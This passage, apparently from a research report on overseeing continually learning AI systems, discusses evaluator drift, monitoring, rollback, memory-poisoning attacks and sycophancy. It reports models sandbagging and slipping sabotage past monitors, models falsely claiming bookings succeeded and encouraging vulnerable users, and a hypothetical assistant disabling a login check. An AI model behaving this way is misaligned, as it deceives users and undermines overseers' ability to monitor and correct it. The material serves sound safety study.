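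Under the last rule, the evaluator rejects more good answers over time. If the reasons added each month reject another 0.5% of good answers, about 6% will fail after a year, and people will have to go back through the list.

For the coding assistant, the best arrangement seems to be a fixed core of human-labelled cases combined with a grader that learns. The core protects against failures the developer already knows about, and the grader may catch new ones. This also offers a practical way to meet Koch's requirement that some criterion stay fixed during any decision to keep a change, because the core stays the same while the grader changes.

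#### How fast results correct a bad evaluator

Real results are another check that the system doesn't fully control. If an assistant scores well but the code it writes keeps failing, customers will eventually leave. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that this correction can be very slow. In their model, a faulty evaluator guides the agents' search for better behaviour, but actual success determines which lines of agents grow. A line that kept the right behaviour eventually outgrows those that followed the evaluator.

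With the settings of Lo and Zhao's main simulation, the agents' shortfall, as measured by the evaluator, halves in less than one generation. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose a certain action 60% of the time, but the evaluator's target is 50%. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the population's true loss then takes about 17 generations to halve. If the target is 55%, it takes about 68, because a smaller error gives the better line of agents less of an advantage. The correction also depends on some line having kept the right behaviour, and a developer that sends one set of weights to all its customers has no such line.

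### Developers whose models help build their successors

If a developer's models, staff and training pipeline count as one system (the wide boundary), the leading AI companies already run systems that help change themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which used Anthropic's own models as raters.

The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 (the "leads" level), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated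 in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5. The ratings came from internal work records, including Slack messages.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

A constant rating error can't explain much of the rise. If the raters had wrongly put 10% of lesser work at AL4 all along, February's figure would have been about 10% or more, but it was below 1%. An error that grew is harder to rule out. Most work may have been far below AL4 in February, but by August much of it may have been close to the line between collaborating and leading, where raters are most likely to disagree. The raters may also have changed between the two dates. And if Claude's agents write some of the messages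 and summaries in the records, they influence the evidence about their own contribution, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant did with its logs.

Outside evaluators could test all of this with access to the records:

- People rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 tasks, chance would move a share of 26% by about four points either way.
- A model from another company rates the same sample, to show whether Claude is generous to its own work.
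- The August raters go back over February's records, so that both figures come from the same raters.
- The evaluators compare the ratings with facts that no agent writes, such as how often a person stopped or redirected the work.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index, with third parties validating it.

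#### What outside assessors added

METR has since studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, examining internal data and interviewing employees over about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

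Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Individual productivity differs from a company's progress, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take, but the gap between the two is a good reason not to rely on self-reports. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

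Access to private data let METR correct Anthropic's public account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which someone with only that report could not have established.

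METR's independence had limits. The benchmark scores came from Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index, so METR drew its own conclusions from measurements that the company had largely made. Anthropic could also redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

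In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and a second group of assessors with the same access could check the evidence without publishing it.

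Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its employees. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Embedded evaluators will depend on the company even more, because they can't work without its continued permission. They would be more independent if the company agreed in advance how long they may stay, what they may see and what they may publish, and could not change those terms after an unwelcome finding.

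## Watching the system between tests and undoing a bad update

Even an independent evaluator checks the coding assistant only on test days, but the assistant's notes take effect as soon as it writes them. Some faults will therefore reach users, so the developer has to notice them during ordinary use and then undo them.

In *Monitoring AI systems*, Onnes (2022) considers monitoring during use especially helpful when a model can change. In Onnes's design, people write down what they expect of a system in a particular workplace, and a separate program flags output that doesn't meet those expectations. Anomaly detection, the more familiar approach, builds a statistical profile of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. That profile goes out of date as a system learns. If the developer doesn't update it, it flags useful new behaviour along with harmful behaviour, and if the developer keeps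 refitting it to recent behaviour, a slow decline starts to count as normal.

Written rules such as "never switch off a security check without asking" don't have this problem, because a monitor that applies them to the assistant's actions works the same way whatever the assistant has learned. But the monitor catches only harms that somebody thought to write a rule for, and only when the assistant is about to act. For earlier warning, the developer has to look at what the assistant stores, what it writes while reasoning, and what happens inside its network.

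### Reading the notes

The assistant's notes are a partial, readable record of how it came to behave as it does, which a fixed model without memory doesn't have. The developer can search all 1,000 files for the word "password", compare this week's version of a file with last week's, and edit a single line.

Suppose the assistant writes 20,000 notes a week across all the teams. Nobody will read them all, so the developer has a model screen each one and has people read a random sample. If a sample of 300 contains no harmful notes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the notes are harmful, but that could still mean almost 200 harmful notes a week.

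Screening each note separately also misses some harm. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that stores fragments in separate conversations, each harmless until the agent retrieves them together. Rewriting can hide harm as well. In the SkillJack study, safety checks detected 98.5% of the poisoned records of an agent's work, but only 11.4% of the skills the agent extracted from those records. The developer should therefore screen the raw records before the assistant summarises them.

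A summary can also drop the source of a statement. An assistant might shorten a programmer's "I think we can skip the login check on the test machine" to "Skip the login check", which turns a guess into an instruction and removes the limit to the test machine. AuthMem-Bench tests for this by giving agents the same statement from sources with and without the authority to permit an action. Chen and colleagues report that storing a structured label for authority with each memory cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero in 350 pairs of cases. Success on authorised tasks hardly changed, going from 39.7% to 40.0%. Mentioning the source in ordinary prose helped less.

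The developer also needs a log of which notes the assistant read in each session, and whether the software presented them as instructions or as background. Without it, engineers might mistake the effects of a bad note for a fault in the model, then retrain the weights and leave the note in place. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, the effects of poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment in the model.

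### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may catch a harmful plan before the assistant carries it out. The reasoning can also connect an action to a memory, for example when the assistant writes that it will skip the login check because its notes recommend it. Both uses can still work after the weights change, provided the assistant still has to reason in words and those words still reflect what it is going to do.

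Recent evidence on the second condition is worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The news site Forkast reports that Astra's measured control over its own reasoning is 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol.

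OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that most of the findings come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as reporting a decrease in monitorability on the standard tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding this decrease "across most output token lengths".

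OpenAI reports that in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitor that raised the flags relies on the chain of thought, some of the difference could come from less informative reasoning.

Astra and Sol are different models, so none of this shows that further training makes a given model's reasoning less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written words. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. This kind of monitoring would be impossible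 for a system that stopped reasoning in words, whether or not it kept learning.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought preserves information about its eventual output, and concentrates on the least informative examples. The method doesn't specify which behaviour a monitor will later look for, so it is less likely to teach the model to satisfy one particular monitor. It improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, including for models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand. A decline is therefore at least partly avoidable. But the coding assistant's Sunday training rewards only code that users accept, so nothing in it keeps the reasoning informative.

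The developer can measure the effect by keeping one monitor fixed and giving it sessions from each version of the assistant, including some that people have confirmed contain harmful actions. Suppose the monitor at release catches 70% of those actions without seeing the assistant's reasoning and 90% with it. If the figures six months later are 70% and 75%, the reasoning now adds five percentage points instead of 20. The developer would then have to rely more on monitoring actions, or add training that makes the reasoning informative again.

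### Probes after a change in the weights

At each layer of the network, the model represents a request as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. It takes the list $x$ from one layer and computes a score

$$s = w\cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ gives each number a weight and $b$ is a constant. A probe for harmful requests flags a request if its score exceeds a threshold. It needs only a few hundred labelled examples and costs almost nothing to run.

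Sunday's training doesn't change the probe, but it changes how the network computes $x$. Harmful and harmless requests might then differ in a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Or they might still differ in the old direction, but with all their scores shifted up or down, so that the old threshold is wrong.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested how much of a problem this is. He trained probes on four base models with roughly 7 to 32 billion weights, using 450 requests. These use the same alarming words in harmless and harmful ways, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models made by training the same base further. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model.

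A probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. The AUC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. On a separate set of requests, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

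If the two kinds of request form round clouds of points with equal spread, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. A 30° rotation would leave 87% of it, lowering an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The reasoning models' probes lost less than this, apparently because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the angle is a poor warning sign.

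The coding assistant makes 52 smaller changes a year instead of one large one. If every Sunday's training rotated the direction by 5° the same way, after 18 weeks the probe would be at right angles to it and do no better than guessing. If the rotations were unrelated, the share of the direction still aligned with the probe after a year would average about $(\cos 5^\circ)^{52}\approx 0.82$. That is equivalent to a 35° rotation, and the probes in these experiments still worked after a rotation that large. The developer can't know in advance which case applies, so it should retest the probe after every update.

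The threshold needs more attention than the AUC. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags anything above 2. It catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones. If an update lowers every score by half a point, the AUC stays the same, but the probe now catches only 69% of harmful requests. Tsatsos saw a shift in the opposite direction. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

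The probes were partly detecting alarming language. On the separate requests, a classifier that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. Changes to the model's weights can't invalidate the text classifier, which is also simpler, so a developer that updates every week may do better with it where the probe's advantage is as small as 0.03.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways to handle probes while a model trains: freezing them, adjusting them after each update, or retraining them from scratch. Its experiments also train the model against the probes, which risks making them less reliable as monitors, but a developer who keeps probes out of training has the same three options. Running both a frozen and a retrained probe seems most useful. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the model still separates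 harmful from harmless requests, but in a new direction. If both get worse, the model may be separating them less clearly.

### Features after a change in the weights

A probe detects one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature, for example as "legal disclaimers" or "Python code". If the dictionary still worked after an update, the developer could see which features the update had strengthened or weakened.

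Results are mixed. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. The approach worked poorly for Gemma 2B. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues found that old dictionaries reconstructed chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse across three model families. The old features still mattered in the new models, but they were active in different patterns.

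*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared the activations of a model with a billion weights before and after four kinds of further training. The cosine similarity of the raw activations, where 1 means the same direction, never fell below 0.96. Expressed as features from a frozen dictionary, the same activations had similarities as low as 0.557. The feature similarity in a late layer was 0.707 after 2,000 examples of safety training.

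The gap may exaggerate how much the model has changed, though Chopra reads it as a large hidden change. Tsatsos points out that a few very large numbers can dominate raw activations and keep their similarity high. Features have the opposite problem. A feature counts as zero below a cut-off, so a small drop can switch it off completely. The developer can't tell from either figure whether a monitor built on these features still works.

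The amount of change also varies with the model and the training. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and found that this mainly affected a small subset of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), training a model that links images and text lowered the overall similarity between its new and original representations to 0.40. A penalty on moving away from the original representations limited the change and kept the old dictionary usable. This penalty is a distance limit and has the same weaknesses for rare harms as other distance limits, but here it would at least keep a monitor working.

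### Checking safety mechanisms after each update

A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a method it calls differential interpretability, which would go beyond probes for single properties. For example, if researchers knew which parts of a model make it refuse harmful requests, the developer could check after every update whether those parts were still there.

One argument for monitoring a model's internal mechanisms is that it could take less work than testing its outputs. A developer can't test every possible prompt, but if 50 features produce refusals, it can check those 50 after each batch of training. The check might also give earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model fails ordinary tests. The Oxford post describes this as a research gap. Existing methods describe a model at one moment, and the tools are not yet good or efficient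 enough to run continuously.

Developers lack a reliable way to recognise the same feature in different dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two dictionaries, trained on the same model from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. If the 50 refusal features were typical, a second dictionary would contain about 15 of them even though the model hadn't changed. A developer who trained a new dictionary every Sunday couldn't tell whether the model had lost a feature or the new dictionary had missed it by chance. Using a frozen dictionary avoids this problem but may miss new features. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, can show which features the models share and which are new, but 52 weekly versions would need many such comparisons.

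The developer also needs to know that the features on its list are the ones that produce refusals. Tsatsos cites a 2026 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that how a model computes a refusal depends on how its developer trained it, and that some training methods produce a distinct mechanism. So all 50 features could survive an update while refusals fail for another reason, or the features could disappear because the model now refuses by other means. To test the list, the developer could switch the features off in a copy of each new version and see whether refusals drop as much as they did before.

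*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an early way to check every update. The method pauses training at intervals, runs the same 115 neutral prompts, and averages the model's activations. It measures how far the average has moved along seven directions that represent character traits and in the features of a frozen dictionary, then uses that movement to predict how misaligned the model has become. This could help the coding assistant's developer decide which Sunday's weights to test more thoroughly, but it wouldn't show that any safety mechanism was intact.

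### Snapshots and the update log

Once monitoring reveals a fault, the developer needs an earlier state to return to and a record of everything that happened since. Each snapshot of a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes 140 GB. Weekly snapshots add up to about 7.3 TB a year, which fits on one large hard drive. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the developer may also have to save the training algorithm's working values. These commonly consist of two extra four-byte numbers per weight, which add 560 GB a week and bring the yearly total to about 36 TB.

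Storage becomes a constraint only when the model changes much more often. Saving a new version of a model this size every five hours would take about 245 TB a year for the weights alone, and saving one every minute would take about 74,000 TB. A developer can reduce this by training a small add-on to the weights and saving only that. Notes take much less space. If each of the 1,000 teams has a 100 KB file, daily copies of all the files take about 37 GB a year.

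Developers must also keep snapshots for longer than faults take to surface. If a developer kept only the last four weeks' weights and discovered in week 9 a fault that began in week 3, all its remaining copies would be faulty.

The log links each update to its source. For each note, it would record the session and feedback that led to it, who or what approved it, and which other notes the assistant had read at the time, so the developer can trace what came from a bad note. For Sunday's training, the log would list the examples used and which version of the assistant had written each one. The assistant must not be able to edit the log. The Oxford post suggests that regulators require logs of what a model learned during use, but for weights a log can record only what went into the training, not what the model learned from it. The developer would also have to keep customers' code for months,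 which some customers may not agree to.

### A fault from week 3, found in week 9

On the Wednesday of week 3, one team's assistant writes a note that tests run faster with the login check switched off. Following that note, it later switches off the check in code for the live product. The programmers are busy and accept the code, so the training that Sunday makes all the teams' assistants slightly more likely to do the same. On the Tuesday of week 9, another customer finds a page that anyone can open without logging in.

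The developer stops all learning and saves the current state as evidence. It also isolates the suspect note so that only investigators can read it, not the assistant. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating suspect state and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find anything else it affected. Until the repair is ready, customers get the weights saved on the Sunday of week 2, if those pass today's tests.

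If the developer doesn't know when the fault began, it can find the first faulty version by binary search of the saved weights. With eight versions, from weeks 1 to 8, this takes three tests. If the fault appears in tests of weeks 4 and 3 but not week 2, it began in week 3. This works only if the fault persists in every later version. The developer must also test the weights without the team's notes, since the note alone could produce the same behaviour.

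The log then leads to everything that came from the note:

| What came from the note | How the developer finds it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Four later notes by the same team's assistant | The log of notes read in each session | Isolates them, then deletes or rewrites them |
| 300 accepted pieces of code used in training | Session records and the training log | Leaves them out of retraining |
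| Weights from six Sundays, weeks 3 to 8 | The training log | Replaces them |
| Notes that other teams' assistants wrote while using those weights | Dates, then a search for login and security | Reviews the matches and isolates doubtful ones |
| Code in customers' products | Session records and the customers' own searches | Tells the customers, who must fix it |

Permanently restoring the week-2 weights would be simplest, but the assistant would lose six weeks of learning, including any safety repairs. If the developer had trained away a different security fault in week 6, that fault would come back. The developer could instead start from the week-2 weights and repeat the six weeks of training without the 300 bad examples. At one night per run, this would take six nights, plus testing.

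Retraining still won't produce the assistant that would have existed without the fault. From week 4 onwards, users were reacting to code from affected weights, and an unaffected assistant would have written different code and received different reactions. The log may also miss some of the bad examples, and if it misses a tenth of them, 30 stay in the training data. The developer might therefore leave out every example from weeks 3 to 8 that involves logging in, and accept that the assistant will learn that part of the work more slowly.

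Restoring the weights without checking the notes could undo the repair. If a bad note remains in one file, the assistant may follow it again, users may accept the result, and the next Sunday's training will bring the habit back.

### Deleting a note and unlearning a lesson

A note is easy to delete, but its effects can remain. Chen and colleagues report in the SkillJack study that 80.0% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded after the researchers deleted the poisoned records behind those skills. Another study, EVOMAL, planted eight malicious skills in a shared library. Agents copied the harmful pattern into 31 to 64 new skills, depending on the model, so deleting the original eight would have removed only a small part of the problem. However, each copy is a separate piece of text that the developer could find with a good log and delete without affecting anything else.

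A lesson in the weights has no such location. As in the example, the developer can retrain from a snapshot that predates the lesson and leave out the training examples that taught it. This is easier for a system that learns in weekly steps than for a fixed model, whose developer may have to go back to an early stage of a very long training run. The retrained system may still pick up the same lesson from other examples that the lesson helped produce.

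Machine unlearning is meant to remove unwanted behaviour by adjusting the current weights instead of retraining, but it is not yet reliable. Chen and colleagues warn that it may remove only the visible behaviour, which can return when somebody rephrases the request or trains the model further. They don't measure how often this happens. The risk from further training is serious for the coding assistant, because it trains every Sunday.

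The developer can test whether any of the unlearned behaviour remains by trying to teach it again. It trains two copies on the same bad examples, one that has been through unlearning and one that never learned to skip login checks. If the first starts skipping checks after 20 examples and the second only after 200, unlearning has probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

For now, retraining from a clean snapshot is safer whenever the developer has one. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary fix, or when the unwanted learning happened before the oldest snapshot.

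### Evidence that repairs last

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on repairing the effects of a bad update or on how systems behave once learning resumes. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and defences they compared, ten directly tested whether unsafe behaviour became visible. None directly tested rollback or whether a deletion had removed every trace, although two groups offered partial evidence on each. The comparison covers selected studies, so it doesn't show how common such tests are in the field.

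Some of the partial evidence comes from the skill filter by Mao and colleagues, which withdraws skills that later lead to harm. In the runs they tested, agents didn't retrieve the withdrawn skills again, but the researchers didn't track everything the agents had already made with those skills.

Chen and colleagues propose a fuller test. Researchers would plant a fault, let the system learn from it, wait, and then give the system a task that triggers the fault. After repairing the system, they would check for remaining effects, switch learning back on, and check again after a set number of updates. If the fault returns after those updates, it may have survived in something nobody found, or the system may have learned it again.

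The coding assistant could easily relearn to switch off the login check, because tests still run faster without it. Another team's assistant may write the same note next month. The developer therefore has to change what the assistant may learn as well as remove what it learned, for example by blocking any note about switching off a security check unless a named person has approved it. The developer should then repeat the login tests after one, two, four and eight weeks of renewed learning, and keep the week-2 snapshot at least until the last test.

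## When users and the system change each other

By week 9, some programmers have stopped reading the assistant's code closely, and others have learned to word their requests so that it asks no questions. Restoring the week-2 weights doesn't undo these habits, and the restored assistant learns from what the programmers accept.

Tests of the system alone can't detect such a change. If the assistant writes insecure code in 5% of its answers and programmers catch 80% of the cases, 1% of its answers put a flaw into a product. If the programmers come to trust the assistant and catch only 40%, that rises to 3%, although its test scores stay the same. Three times as much insecure code then also counts as approved in Sunday's training.

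### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the basic mathematics of performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of the model's error. Retraining then chooses

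$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

so each new model is the best fit to data that the previous model helped to produce.

In the simplest case, the model makes a single prediction $\theta$ of a population's mean, and the loss is the squared error. The population responds to the prediction, so that its mean becomes $1+0.5\,\theta$. The mean is also the prediction with the smallest squared error, which gives

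$$\theta_{t+1}=1+0.5\,\theta_t.$$

Starting from 0, retraining gives predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. At 2, the prediction equals the population's mean and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Each retrained model fits its training data as well as possible, and the gap between the prediction and the mean it leads to shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. An evaluator who watched only this error would see steady improvement and miss that the population's mean rose from 1 toward 2.

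If the response is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and never settle. The general condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights. The curvature $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges to a single stable model if

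$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the limit is 1. A response of 0.5 is below this limit, and 1.2 is above it.

Retraining can also fail to settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast might alternate in a similar way if drivers crowded onto whichever road it showed as clear.

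A process that settles may still change people a great deal. With a response of 0.9, the simple example converges to 10, ten times the original mean. The theorem does not address whether that outcome is desirable.

The theorem doesn't cover the coding assistant, because the loss of a large neural network lacks the required curvature. The theorem also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times, which is false if users remember what they learned from the versions in between. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops some of these conditions. It notes that when people respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, but it proves that some algorithms that learn continuously can still reach a form of stability, no matter how the population responds.

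### When changing users pays

Ordinary retraining takes each round's data as given, so it doesn't look for ways to make people easier to predict, though such ways can exist. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on the model's prediction, and their example can be extended to two groups of people. Suppose an event happens to 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and each prediction moves the group's true rate away from 50% by a fifth of the prediction's own distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which exactly match the resulting rates. A model that predicts 83% and 17% exaggerates, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it pushes the true rates to 77% and 23%, and outcomes are easier to predict when rates are closer to 0% or 100%.

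A developer who compared several models by their error after release would therefore prefer the one that exaggerates. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this kind of comparison changes what a system learns. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise the system's score but the learning algorithm doesn't produce it, and they tested what reveals such incentives.

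In one test, a program could gain half a point now but would then lose a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to take the half point, because a program that responds only to immediate reward has no reason to change its surroundings for a later gain. Simple learning programs took the half point. Then the researchers added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many programs now gave up the half point to avoid the later loss, even though the reward was the same.

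A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests changed faster and further. A remedy that rotated the programs among separate environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

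The coding assistant's Sunday training resembles the simple programs because it uses only that week's reactions. If the developer ran ten versions for three months and kept the one with the highest acceptance rate, doing so would add an outer loop. This would carry the usual risk of selecting by a faulty score, and the developer might also end up keeping the version that had best taught programmers to accept code without reading it.

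### Training on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion weights directly on the approval of users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since users disliked hearing about errors.

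In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, but it learned to recognise these users from their descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain two such users on average, and 13% of samples that size would contain none. The model scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity.

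The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. The results show that a small minority of users who reward such behaviour could be enough for a model to learn it, but not how many real people would reward it, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable.

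A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

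OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the GPT‑4o update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It began restoring the old version three days after completing the release. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

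GPT-4o's weights didn't change between updates, so developers of fixed models can have this problem too. But each update to a fixed model has a launch at which somebody can object. A system that trains on users' reactions every week could become more sycophantic in steps too small for anyone to notice.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also protect against such failures, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate tricks for long. Composer, for instance, learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the training process discarded examples containing them. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. In a comparison of versions, training on users' reactions increased the number of edits that stayed in their code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These figures are encouraging if programmers were judging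 the code as carefully as before, but both would also improve if programmers had started checking it less.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average across the models, 51% of responses described the writer as not at fault.

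The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that didn't simply take their side. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. Training a system on these ratings would reward it for the conversations that made people more one-sided.

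One conversation can't show whether such effects build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Participants in the three AI groups were to have 12 conversations about personal matters. All three AIs ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions, and none had access to earlier conversations.

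People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, even though the AI stayed the same. Their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI's advice was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70). These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and there was no significant effect on time spent with others or on intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, so the effects of ordinary use may be smaller.

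Offering a choice of styles may not help. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

Personalisation can also change how the system behaves. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Memory profiles caused the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some models also became more agreeable when given artificial text that came from no user, so part of the effect may come from having any long context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) proposes separating the causes by pairing the same question with either a profile that fits the person asking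 or one that doesn't.

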